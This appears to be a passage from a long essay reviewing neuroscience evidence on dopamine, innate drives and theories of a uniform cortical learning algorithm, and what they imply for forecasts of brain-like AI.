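Drives can guide learning only if their signals reach the circuits that learn. The best-studied route uses dopamine, which neurons in the midbrain release into the striatum and elsewhere. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After the monkeys learned that a light or sound preceded the juice, the neurons responded to this cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped when it was due.

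In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches a quantity that AI researchers were already using to train value functions, the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value the animal predicts for its current situation. When it moves to the next situation, it receives a reward r, which may be zero, and V(next) is the value it predicts for that new situation. As in the value function, γ discounts later rewards. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse, and the animal adjusts V(now) in the same direction.

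The table shows the formula's results for Schultz's experiment if the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, the cue comes one step before the juice, and the monkey can't tell when the cue will appear.

| Event | r | γV(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Cue after learning | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Burst |
| Juice after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
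| Juice omitted after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

In Byrnes's scheme, the steering subsystem supplies the reward r, and the learning subsystem supplies both value estimates V. A burst of dopamine depends on what the animal has learned to expect as well as on the reward, so it is not the same thing as a reward.

Dopamine can also cause learning. Rats normally ignore a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the reward. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and others reported that rats learned about the new cue when they stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived. The formula predicts this result if the stimulation acts as a positive δ.

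Later findings have complicated this account. Mark Howe and Daniel Dombeck reported in 2016 that some dopamine fibres in mice are active when the mice start to run, even without a reward. William Menegas, Naoshige Uchida and others found in 2018 that the dopamine neurons supplying the rear of the striatum respond to new or threatening things and teach mice to avoid them. Marblestone notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. If different parts of the learning subsystem receive different training signals, one formula for reward won't describe them all. This is a problem for the idea of a single error signal, but Byrnes expects the steering subsystem to send many kinds.

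Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and others challenged the prediction-error formula in 2022. They gave mice drops of sugar water at unpredictable times and found that the dopamine response to each drop grew. Under the usual account, it should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The researchers proposed that dopamine prompts the animal to look back for the cause of an important event. Uchida, Samuel Gershman and others have since defended the prediction-error account, arguing that it can explain much of the disputed data if the model represents the animal's situation in enough detail. Both accounts still need something that marks sugar as important.

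The connection between drives and dopamine is less clear than drives or dopamine alone. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* traces thirst signals from the subfornical organ to several parts of the hypothalamus, but says it is still hard to explain fully how thirst makes water rewarding.

### Newborns and animals without a cortex

If the learning subsystem starts out useless, anything useful a newborn does must come from the steering subsystem or from learning in the womb. Newborns seem drawn to faces. Mark Johnson, John Morton and others reported in 1991 that babies less than an hour old turned further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. Morton and Johnson attributed this to a circuit below the cortex, which would give the cortex faces to learn from. Studies of macaques raised without seeing faces provide mixed evidence for such a circuit.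 Japanese macaques in one study still preferred to look at faces, but the monkeys that Arcaro and Livingstone raised looked mainly at hands.

The innate preference may be very crude. Francesca Simion and others found that newborns also prefer patterns that don't resemble faces, as long as most of the elements are in the upper half. But a crude detector might be good enough if it only has to direct attention.

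Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over only gradually during the first year and beyond. Some of the strongest evidence comes from infant rats, whose motor cortex responds to movements that the brainstem has produced, including twitches during sleep. The timing is harder to establish in humans, because researchers can't silence a baby's motor cortex to see what changes. If Blumberg and Adolph are right, many studies of infants have credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

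Imitation would be harder to explain this way, since a baby would have to match an adult's face to its own, which it has never seen. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues after an adult did. Byrnes describes a rival explanation, that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. A 2016 study by Janine Oostenbroek and others tested 106 babies repeatedly between one and nine weeks of age and found no reliable imitation. Meltzoff and others replied that its methods were likely to miss the effect. If newborns don't imitate, Byrnes has one less behaviour to explain, but this wouldn't be positive evidence that their cortex starts out useless.

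Tests on older babies are even harder to interpret. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn.

Raising animals without a cortex avoids some of these difficulties. Lars-Magnus Bjursten and others reported in 1976 that cats which had lost their cortex as kittens ate, drank and groomed themselves, and that females mated and cared for their young. In 1981 Michael Murphy, MacLean and Sue Hamilton reported that hamsters whose neocortex they had destroyed at birth grew up to show the usual behaviour of their species, including play and maternal care. The drives behind these behaviours therefore don't originate in the neocortex.

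But when the researchers also destroyed older cortex near the midline and part of the hippocampus, the hamsters didn't play and were poor mothers. Byrnes assigns both regions to the learning subsystem. Hamsters might normally learn some of what they need for play and mothering, or the destroyed tissue might have held something innate. The surgery left the striatum and cerebellum in place, so the animals could still learn a good deal.

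### How clean is the division?

Circuits in the steering subsystem change with experience, but Byrnes argues that most of these changes are simple. He compares them to variables in a computer program, like the connection in the mouse hypothalamus that stores a count of fights won. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a lasting appetite for it. According to *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, obesity makes hunger neurons respond less to fat, and the effect lasts. Mice placed on a high platform are more afraid the second time, even 30 days later. In each case, the genome could have specified in advance what changes and in which direction.

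The alignment of maps in the superior colliculus is a harder case. An animal has to turn its eyes to the same place whether it sees or hears something there, and its maps for sight, sound and eye movement can adjust to stay aligned. Byrnes guesses that the whole system might have only eight adjustable quantities, though he says it could be more complicated. Eric Knudsen's work on barn owls suggests that it is. When young owls wear prisms that shift their view, the map of sound in their midbrain shifts to match what they see. Krista Hyde and Knudsen reported in 2002 that destroying a small part of the midbrain's visual map stopped this adjustment only in the matching part of the sound map. The owl must therefore correct different parts of the map separately, which takes more than a few overall settings. But the map doesn't seem to start out useless, so this is fine adjustment of an innate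 circuit, not learning from scratch.

Mice can learn to ignore the looming disc. Mederos and colleagues blocked mice from reaching their shelter with a barrier, then showed them discs of increasing contrast. After they removed the barrier, the mice rarely fled. If the researchers silenced the higher visual areas during training, the mice didn't learn to ignore the discs and kept fleeing. Silencing those areas after training made no difference, so the memory had to be stored elsewhere. The researchers traced it to the vLGN. Silencing this region in trained mice made them flee again.

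Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, had already found that signals from the vLGN to the superior colliculus change with an animal's previous experience of threats. Since the vLGN acts directly on an innate escape circuit, it seems to belong with the steering subsystem. The change could still be as simple as reducing one fear. But here the cortex trains a steering circuit, while Byrnes's scheme emphasises training signals from the steering subsystem to the cortex.

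The reward signal, r in the formula, can also depend partly on learning. Young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise until they can reproduce it. As Marblestone explains, the birds' dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and the corrections stop when the bird sings to a mate. The bird may be born wanting to copy a song, but it has to learn which song to copy.

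The most serious evidence against the division is innate behaviour that seems to need the learning subsystem. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, lesions of the amygdala blocked all defensive responses to looming discs. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes experiments in which mice stopped moving when a light flashed, but much less after researchers silenced cells in V1. *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues* attributes defence against approaching sounds to the cortex and striatum. In *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits*, activating certain amygdala neurons made mice drink when they weren't thirsty.

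The drinking result is the easiest to reconcile with Byrnes's view, because the amygdala of an adult mouse could have learned to drive drinking from a lifetime of experience with water. Adult mice have also heard many sounds come closer, and could have learned from them. The amygdala lesions are harder to explain, since mice flee from the disc the first time they see it. The lesions might have disrupted the midbrain circuit indirectly. Laboratory mice have also seen hands reach into their cages from above, and might have learned something from this.

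The evidence for innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem is strong, and the neocortex is evidently not their source. The claim that everything in the learning subsystem starts out useless is less certain, and the amygdala is the most doubtful case. Researchers could test it by raising mice in the dark, temporarily silencing the amygdala, and then showing the mice a looming disc as the first thing they ever see. If these mice failed to flee but untreated mice raised the same way fled, at least part of the amygdala would belong in the steering subsystem. Byrnes could move it there, as he did with the pallidum, and keep the rest of his scheme, but a similar result for the neocortex would damage the scheme much more.

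## Theories of a single cortical algorithm and the arguments against them

A burst of dopamine reaches many neurons at once, so by itself it can't determine which of their connections should change. In *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls learning from such a signal inefficient, because every neuron gets the same one. Any theory of a common cortical algorithm must solve the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to a success or failure.

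### Why backpropagation is hard for neurons

Artificial neural networks solve the problem with backpropagation. A program compares the network's output with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate each neuron's share of the error:

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

Here δⱼ is neuron j's share, δₖ is the error of each neuron k that receives signals from j, wₖⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to k, and f′(zⱼ) is how much j's output responds to a small change in its input. Suppose j connects to one output neuron with strength 0.5, that neuron's output is 0.2 too low, and f′ is 1. Then j's share is 0.1, and the connections from j's active inputs become slightly stronger.

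In 1989 Francis Crick argued that the brain was unlikely to learn by backpropagation. Axons normally carry signals in one direction, so errors would have to return along separate fibres whose connection strengths matched those of the forward ones. A neuron's firing rate also can't be negative, so it can't directly represent a negative error. And backpropagation finishes its forward calculation before starting the backward one, whereas the brain receives sensory input continuously.

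Some of these problems are less serious than they seemed. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and others found that networks can learn even if error signals return through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adapt to them. But two years later Sergey Bartunov and others reported that this method and similar ones did much worse than backpropagation on a large set of photographs.

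The timing problem may be easier to solve. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) simulated networks that learn without separate phases. A synapse changed correctly only when its input and the error signal overlapped in time, and learning was robust only if the window in which the synapse could change lasted 10 to 100 times as long as the stimulus. For cortical signals of tens of milliseconds, this means a window of a few seconds.

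### Predictive coding

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the standard model of predictive coding in 1999. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes its two kinds of unit. Representation units hold an area's current interpretation of its input and predict what that input should be. Error units subtract the prediction from the actual input and pass on the difference:

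e = x − Wr

where x is the input, r is the activity of the representation units, and W is the set of connection strengths that turns r into a prediction. The representation units first adjust r to reduce the error, which amounts to perceiving. The connections then change more slowly, in proportion to e multiplied by r, which amounts to learning.

For example, a representation unit with an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 3.5 predicts an input of 7. If the actual input is 10, the error is 3. With a learning rate of 0.05, the connection strengthens by 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.3, and the same activity now predicts 7.6. The change depends only on activity on the two sides of the synapse, so the network doesn't need a separate backward calculation. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that under certain conditions these changes approximate those of backpropagation.

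When Rao and Ballard trained their model on natural images, it developed units tuned to edges. Its error units also behaved like some V1 cells, which respond much less to a long line than to a short one. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so the higher area predicts them well and leaves little error.

It is less clear which neurons do what. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) reviews a 2012 proposal by André Bastos and others that adapts the canonical circuit to predictive coding. In that proposal, excitatory cells in the upper layers send errors forward and those in the deep layers send predictions back. But in *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, layers 2 and 3 make the prediction and layer 5 receives the actual input. The errors in the second model resemble recordings from awake mice, so such recordings don't yet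 show which layer makes the predictions.

Researchers also often cite recordings showing that people's brains respond more strongly to an odd sound in a regular series, and respond when an expected sound doesn't come. The stronger response to an odd sound could partly reflect neurons responding less to the repeated one. A response to a missing sound is better evidence of prediction, but it doesn't show that the brain has separate error cells. Granier and colleagues cite a more direct candidate, a type of Sst inhibitory cell in the mouse posterior parietal cortex that carries a strong error-correction signal.

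Prediction seems to be widespread in the cortex. *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns* reports that isolated cortical tissue can learn to predict timed patterns. It also reviews evidence that visual cortex can learn when to expect a reward, and that some neurons in touch cortex respond more strongly when an expected event is late. *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input* proposes that sensory neurons are tuned to the features that best predict upcoming input. These findings are consistent with sensory areas sharing an objective, but the areas could use different learning rules to achieve it.

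### Learning from a change in activity

Randall O'Reilly, of the Astera Institute and the University of California, Davis, doesn't think the cortex has separate error cells. In his temporal-derivative theory, the same neurons represent a prediction and then the outcome, and the error is the change between the two. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that no other theory gives an adequate account of the computation, the circuit and the chemistry. In the visual system, the theory works as follows:

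1. Layer 6 cells in higher visual areas send many fairly weak signals to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Together they produce a pattern of activity there, which is the prediction.
2. Certain layer 5 cells in a lower area, such as V1, then fire a burst. Their connections to the pulvinar are few but very strong, so they replace the prediction with the outcome.
3. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. Two-way connections between areas spread the change.
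4. Synapses throughout the network strengthen or weaken according to how activity changed on their two sides.

The rule for each synapse is

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is that of the receiving neuron, the minus sign marks the prediction, and the plus sign marks the outcome. If both activities rise from 1 to 2, the synapse strengthens by 3 units. If both fall from 2 to 1, it weakens by 3. If both stay at 2, nothing changes. This last case distinguishes the theory from standard Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens most when both neurons are highly active.

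In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the incoming fibres and the receiving cell together for 200 milliseconds, either changing the level of stimulation halfway through or keeping it constant, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the strength of the connection half an hour later, relative to a starting strength of 1.

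| Stimulation of incoming fibres | Rule predicts | Measured strength | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 then 50 times a second | Stronger | 1.42 | 12 |
| 50 then 25 times a second | Weaker | 0.73 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | No change | 1.12 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | No change | 1.09 | 11 |

The first two conditions had the same total stimulation but opposite effects, which is hard to reconcile with a rule based on overall activity. But the slices came from the hippocampus, so the experiment doesn't show that the neocortex learns this way. The chemistry is also uncertain. Jang and colleagues suggest that two competing enzymes, one faster than the other, could detect the change, but they didn't test this.

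A simulation based on the theory also learned useful categories. In *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar*, O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues (2020) showed a simulated visual system short films of 156 objects from 20 categories. The system learned only from its errors in predicting V1's next input, yet its higher layers came to group the objects by shape, much as people did. Comparison networks that used ordinary backpropagation to predict the films learned no categories beyond the similarities already in the images.

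This is impressive, but the researchers had tried many arrangements of the network. They built in separate pathways for what an object is and where it is, and the "where" pathway learned first. The result may therefore owe as much to the wiring as to the learning rule. The wiring also complicates O'Reilly's main argument for the theory, which is that the cortex must approximate backpropagation because nothing else has produced comparably powerful networks.

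The theory also doesn't give every part of the cortex the same rule. O'Reilly and colleagues note that the thalamic relays for V1 and A1 don't receive the necessary bursts. V1 and A1 may instead learn mainly by Hebbian self-organisation, with some indirect help from the pulvinar. If so, the rewired-ferret experiments are weak evidence about how the rest of the cortex learns. O'Reilly also describes a faster kind of learning in layer 5 output cells, in which a synapse keeps a trace of recent activity for several seconds.

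### Teaching signals in dendrites

A single neuron could also keep errors separate from its other signals. Excitatory cells receive much of their feedback on dendrites far from the cell body, while signals from the senses arrive closer to it. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) and *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits* both propose that the distant dendrites handle errors specific to each neuron.

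In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in mice. They connected two groups of layer 5 neurons, with four or five neurons in each, to a striped pattern on a screen. To earn a reward, a mouse had to turn the pattern to a target angle by making one group more active than the other. Because the researchers had set this rule, they knew which way each neuron's activity needed to change.

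When the pattern moved towards the target, dendritic signals grew relative to those at the cell body in the first group and shrank in the second. When it moved away, the changes reversed. A broadcast signal should have affected both groups the same way. Activating inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites abolished the error signals and disrupted learning.

This is strong evidence that cortical neurons receive individual error signals, although Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or only guide activity at the time. The signals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling, rather than its size, which standard backpropagation uses. The experiment covered only the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation. Repeating it in V1 and prefrontal cortex would help show whether different areas assign credit in the same way.

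### The Thousand Brains theory

Hawkins's theory gives each column a much larger role. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) propose that a single column can learn a complete model of an object. To do this, the column needs information about where its patch of skin or retina is relative to the object.

Suppose a finger touches a cup. The deep layers of a column calculate the finger's location on the cup, and layer 4 combines this with what the finger feels, such as a curved edge. Cells in the upper layers represent every known object with that feature at that location. As the finger moves, new features eliminate candidates until only the cup remains. Columns for other fingers do the same, and sideways connections between the columns help them converge on the same object faster. The name "Thousand Brains" refers to these many parallel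 models.

The error signal stays within the column. In the neuron model that Hawkins's company uses, dendrites learn to recognise patterns that usually come just before their cell fires. A cell that has predicted its input fires slightly early and silences its neighbours. If no cell predicted the input, the whole group fires, which signals a surprise and starts new learning. The synapses follow a Hebbian-like rule, so no error has to travel back through a series of areas.

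In simulations, a small network with one column learned to recognise hundreds of objects, and networks with several columns needed fewer movements to recognise them. But the researchers supplied the location signal, so the simulations didn't test whether a column can calculate it. Hawkins expects columns to use something like grid cells, which track an animal's position and lie in older cortex next to the hippocampus. In 2021 Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported grid cells in rats' touch cortex, but these tracked the rat's position in a room, not a whisker's position on an object.

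Hawkins extends the theory to language and planning by suggesting that columns also assign locations to abstract ideas. A 2016 study by Alexandra Constantinescu, Timothy Behrens and others offers some indirect support. They scanned people who had learned to treat birds with different neck and leg lengths as points in a two-dimensional space, and found a grid-like signal in several areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex.

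These theories are hard to tell apart by how well they reproduce the responses of sensory neurons. Dean and colleagues point out that Saxe's team compared several learning algorithms and found that they gave similar results, with none obviously better. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) describes another account, in which V1 learns to compress its input. Emanuel Todorov has extended a common algorithm to motor cortex, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that planning seems to require more sophisticated inference.

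### Ten computations

Marcus and colleagues doubt that any one of these theories could cover the whole cortex. They list ten computations that it might perform, along with possible circuits for each. These are five of them:

| Computation | Example | Possible circuit | Likely place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid classification | Recognising a dog at a glance | Layers of simple and complex cells | Visual system |
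| Working memory | Remembering a phone number | Cells that keep one another active | Prefrontal cortex |
| Sequencing | Producing syllables in order | Groups of cells that fire in a chain | Language and motor areas |
| Routing | Attending to colour and ignoring motion | Networks whose response depends on context | Many areas |
| Variable binding | Distinguishing "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" | Activity in one area that acts as an address for another | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |

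The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, would control when the prefrontal cortex stores or releases information. Marcus and colleagues also point to differences in the tissue. For instance, most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which might help keep a memory active.

One reply is that a single learner can acquire many computations. The list describes what mature circuits do, which doesn't show how they learned to do it. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and others trained a single recurrent network, in which units feed signals back to one another, on 20 tasks involving memory, decisions and categories. Groups of units specialised in different parts of the tasks, although the whole network had learned by one rule.

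Marcus and colleagues themselves provide some of the evidence for this reply. Their example of routing is a recurrent network that learned to select the relevant information. They also mention the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory store, which seems to learn procedures that require variable binding. But its designers had to add the store, so the ability didn't come from the learning rule alone. Similarly, frontal cortex might need special synapses to learn working memory well, and on the middle position, these synapses could count as a setting.

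In 2014 Marcus and colleagues also argued that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language. Large language models have since made a great deal of progress in both, mostly by scaling up repetitive networks. Their success weakens the claim that uniform architectures can't support abstract thought, but it doesn't show that the frontal cortex has a uniform architecture.

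### How much wiring fits in a genome?

People who favour a general learner often argue that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possible letters and so holds 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 0.75 gigabytes

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Specifying one of 86 billion neurons as a target takes 37 bits, so listing every synapse's target would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes. This is more than 600,000 times the size of the genome. Even one bit per synapse would be over 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

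The genome therefore can't contain a wiring list, but it could easily contain different wiring rules for different areas. Suppose the cortex has 100 cell types and each pair of types has its own probability of connecting. At one byte each, those 10,000 probabilities would take up 10 kilobytes. Separate tables for 180 areas would take up 1.8 megabytes, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the genome. A genome doesn't store tables like these, and it has to build the rest of the body too, but lack of space clearly doesn't rule out separate rules for each area.

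Cells can also make a lot of variety from few instructions. Marcus and colleagues mention *Dscam*, a gene from which fruit flies can make tens of thousands of versions of one protein. Neurons use these versions as identity tags, and tags like these could give similar-looking circuits different wiring rules.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the genome's small size. In 2019 he argued that evolution has to compress the instructions for the brain's wiring into the genome, and that this "genomic bottleneck" favours simple rules that can still produce a lot of innate behaviour. Because many animals are competent soon after birth, he thinks such rules contribute more to their abilities than learning does.

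Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and others tested a version of this idea in 2024, using a small network as an artificial genome to generate the connections of a much larger one. This reduced the information needed to specify the connections by several orders of magnitude, yet the larger network could perform nearly as well before any training as a fully trained one. Evolutionary pretraining is therefore possible in principle, even with a small genome. But the networks were tiny compared with the cortex, so the result doesn't establish that a genome could encode useful starting connections for billions of neurons.

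### Random wiring and pattern separation

Another of Byrnes's arguments for learning from scratch depends on how some circuits are wired. The cerebellum, the hippocampus and the insect mushroom body all seem to perform pattern separation, which turns similar inputs into more distinct patterns of activity, and random connections do this well.

Suppose two smells share 80 per cent of the input fibres they activate. Each cell in the next layer receives four fibres at random and fires only if all four are active. A cell that responds to the first smell then has a probability of about 0.41 (0.8⁴) of also responding to the second. The overlap has fallen from 80 to 41 per cent, so later neurons can more easily learn different responses to the two smells.

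In 2013 Sophie Caron, Richard Axel and others found that inputs to the fruit fly's Kenyon cells looked random. If the connections are random, the same cell will respond to different things in different animals, so the genome can't link it to a fixed response and the next layer has to learn. Later wiring maps have shown that some inputs converge more often than chance would predict, which allows for a little innate structure.

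The argument is convincing for the mushroom body and probably for the cerebellum, but weaker for the neocortex. The connections from the thalamus to V1 form an orderly map of the visual field, so the genome at least roughly determines which part of the field each V1 cell will respond to. Random wiring is also better evidence for learning from scratch than for uniformity. Marcus and colleagues discuss "liquid state machines", in which a randomly wired network feeds adjustable output connections. The whole cortex could use one such design, but different areas could also train their output connections by different rules.

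### The analogy with transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, show how widely one design can apply. Ashish Vaswani and others introduced them in 2017 for translation. Three years later, researchers at Google applied nearly the same network to images by cutting each picture into patches and treating the patches like words. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato, a single network with one set of connection strengths, could caption images, hold conversations, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

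This removes the natural objection that seeing, speaking and acting are too different for one algorithm to learn them all. It also illustrates the middle position. Text, images and movements need different conversions before they reach the transformer, much as different senses reach the cortex by different routes. Parts of a trained transformer also perform different computations, even though they all learned by the same rule.

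A general learner is possible, but that doesn't show that the cortex is one. Engineers have practical reasons to reuse a design, such as existing software and chips that run it efficiently. Evolution modifies whatever tissue an animal already has, and it can keep a specialized circuit wherever one helps. Transformers also learn by backpropagation, which the cortex may only approximate, if at all. Other network designs have also worked well on both language and images, which makes the analogy less informative than it would be if only transformers could learn so much.

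### What neuroscientists think

There is little direct evidence of what most neuroscientists believe about uniformity. In 2021 two researchers sent three questions, each offering two deliberately extreme statements, to 135 neuroscientists who had been invited to speak at either of two conferences. Only six replied, and not all of them answered every question.

| Statement closer to uniformity | Opposing statement | Votes |
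|---|---|---|
| A few fairly simple structures repeat across the cortex | Each area has its own set of distinct building blocks | 1 to 3 |
| The genome specifies only where areas lie, how large they are and roughly how they connect | The genome directly encodes how each area processes information | 4 to 1 |
| Understanding one area would give an almost complete picture of the rest | Even a rough understanding requires a detailed study of each area | 0 to 6 |

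If neuroscientists were evenly divided on the last question, six chosen at random would agree unanimously only about 3 per cent of the time. But these six were not a random sample, since fewer than one in twenty of those invited replied. Specialists who study one area in detail may also be unusually reluctant to say that it resembles the others. One respondent refused to choose on the first two questions, objecting that they didn't fit the view that areas develop through plasticity.

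The unanimous answer seems to contradict Byrnes's version of uniformity, in which fully understanding one area would provide most of what is needed to understand the others. But the question didn't distinguish how an area learns from what it has learned. A neuroscientist could believe that V1 and the prefrontal cortex learn by the same rule and still expect to need years of study to work out what each has learned.

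## What a uniform cortex would imply for AI timelines

If the cortex were uniform, researchers would have to discover one learning algorithm instead of 180 area-specific ones. This would weaken the popular view that AI built on the brain's principles must be centuries away because the brain is so complicated. Byrnes argues from four premises that brain-like AI could arrive within a decade or two.

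### The argument in four premises

The argument starts from the claim that a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns. Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT trains a small version of the language model GPT-2 with roughly 600 lines of code. Training sets the final values of the model's 124 million adjustable numbers. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple too, because humans invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems our ancestors faced. He thinks a learner that relies on broad regularities, such as "things are often composed of other things", might eventually work out quantum mechanics, but he can't see how a mass of special-purpose tricks could. This is a good argument that the algorithm is general, but a weaker one that it is simple, and even a simple algorithm can be hard to find.

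The next premise is Byrnes's test of uniformity, that someone who really understood one cortical area would be well on the way to understanding the others.

The argument also assumes that an AI needs only a few innate drives to become competent. *Two subsystems* suggests curiosity, a drive to pay attention to people and their language, and perhaps some signals that help organise the learning subsystem. Curiosity alone might leave an AI endlessly studying the shapes of clouds. Programmers could direct its attention to speech with just a classifier that recognises speech in a recording, which is easy to build today. Byrnes leaves out social drives because people with very different social instincts can all be generally intelligent. But he admits that he doesn't really know what belongs on the list.

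Finally, engineers would have to write the code, debug it, run it on many chips and train it. Byrnes expects this to take only a couple of years.

| Premise | Uniformity it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm is simple | Shared toolkit | A few simple algorithms are manageable, but thousands are not |
| One area reveals most of the rest | One algorithm, local settings | With a shared toolkit, V1 would reveal little about areas that use other tools |
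| A few drives are enough | None | The drives come from the hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Engineering takes a few years | None, though it would help | Engineers could optimise one module and copy it |

Byrnes says his case doesn't depend on uniformity. It could survive if the cortex ran several algorithms, but it would be less likely to hold. Suppose researchers have an 80 per cent chance of working out any given algorithm within 20 years. If the cortex runs ten and each success is independent, the chance of working out all ten in that time is only about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). The real figure would be higher, because methods that reveal one algorithm would help with the next, and an AI might not need all ten. Uniformity could still easily make a difference of decades.

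### Byrnes's estimate

In a forecast added to his series in January 2026, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take less time or more. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he jokes that he would bet on "between zero and infinity years". He is more confident that nobody has a good reason to rule out researchers working out the learning algorithm within 20 years, or even within 5, though he accepts that it could take 100.

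Byrnes's range is best read as one informed person's guess. He doesn't calculate it from the premises, so new evidence about uniformity wouldn't change it by any definite amount.

His views have changed little since. In *My AGI safety research*, on 4 December 2026, Byrnes (2026) still attributed human intelligence to a big "uniform-ish" learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and considered this algorithm more powerful than large language models. He copied this part from the previous year's review with minor updates.

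### Forty-eight years without an agreed algorithm

Mountcastle published his proposal in 1978, and neuroscientists still don't agree on what algorithm the cortex runs. The few who answered the 2021 survey all thought each area would need its own detailed study.

One way to turn a long wait into a forecast is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post, applies it to AI breakthroughs. A formula that reproduces the post's estimates is

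P = t / (t + T)

where T is how many years we have waited so far and P is the probability that the wait ends within the next t years. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance in the next three years is 3/12, or 25 per cent.

The timeline depends heavily on which development we think we are waiting for. The first two cases in the table come from the post, and the third applies the same formula to the cortex.

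| Waiting for | Years so far | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advance as big as the transformer | 9 | 36% | 74% |
| An advance as big as deep learning | 16 | 24% | 61% |
| An agreed cortical algorithm | 48 | 9% | 34% |

The third case is probably too pessimistic. For most of those 48 years, researchers couldn't trace every connection in a cubic millimetre of cortex or look for error signals in single dendrites. Engineers also need only a theory that works, even if neuroscientists don't agree on it. They might already have one without knowing it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986, but its power didn't become clear until about 2012, with faster computers and larger datasets.

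However, the first two cases are too optimistic as forecasts of brain-like AI, because the next big advance in AI might have nothing to do with the brain.

### Wiring, bodies and childhoods

Even under the middle position, an AI might need much of the wiring and many of the settings that vary between areas. Byrnes thinks engineers could copy these details from the neuroscience literature. He also thinks they could leave many of them out, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and some people without a cerebellum live independently and have jobs. The recoveries are weak evidence, since most babies who have a stroke around birth have lifelong problems. Copying may also be difficult, since O'Reilly and colleagues tried many arrangements of pathways just to simulate the visual system.

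Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, makes a more radical objection. Wack argues that the brains of rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) differ in how they generate and distribute feedback signals, and that enlarging one kind would not produce another. In this proposal, human neurons save energy by having fewer ion channels, and that energy goes into long-distance connections. Loops between the cortex and thalamus keep the forward and backward phases of processing in time. If this is right, engineers who had perfectly copied one cortical area would still have to discover the large-scale design. But Wack's four levels are a theoretical proposal and are compatible with a single learning rule, so they cast more doubt on Byrnes's estimate of a couple of years for engineering than on uniformity.

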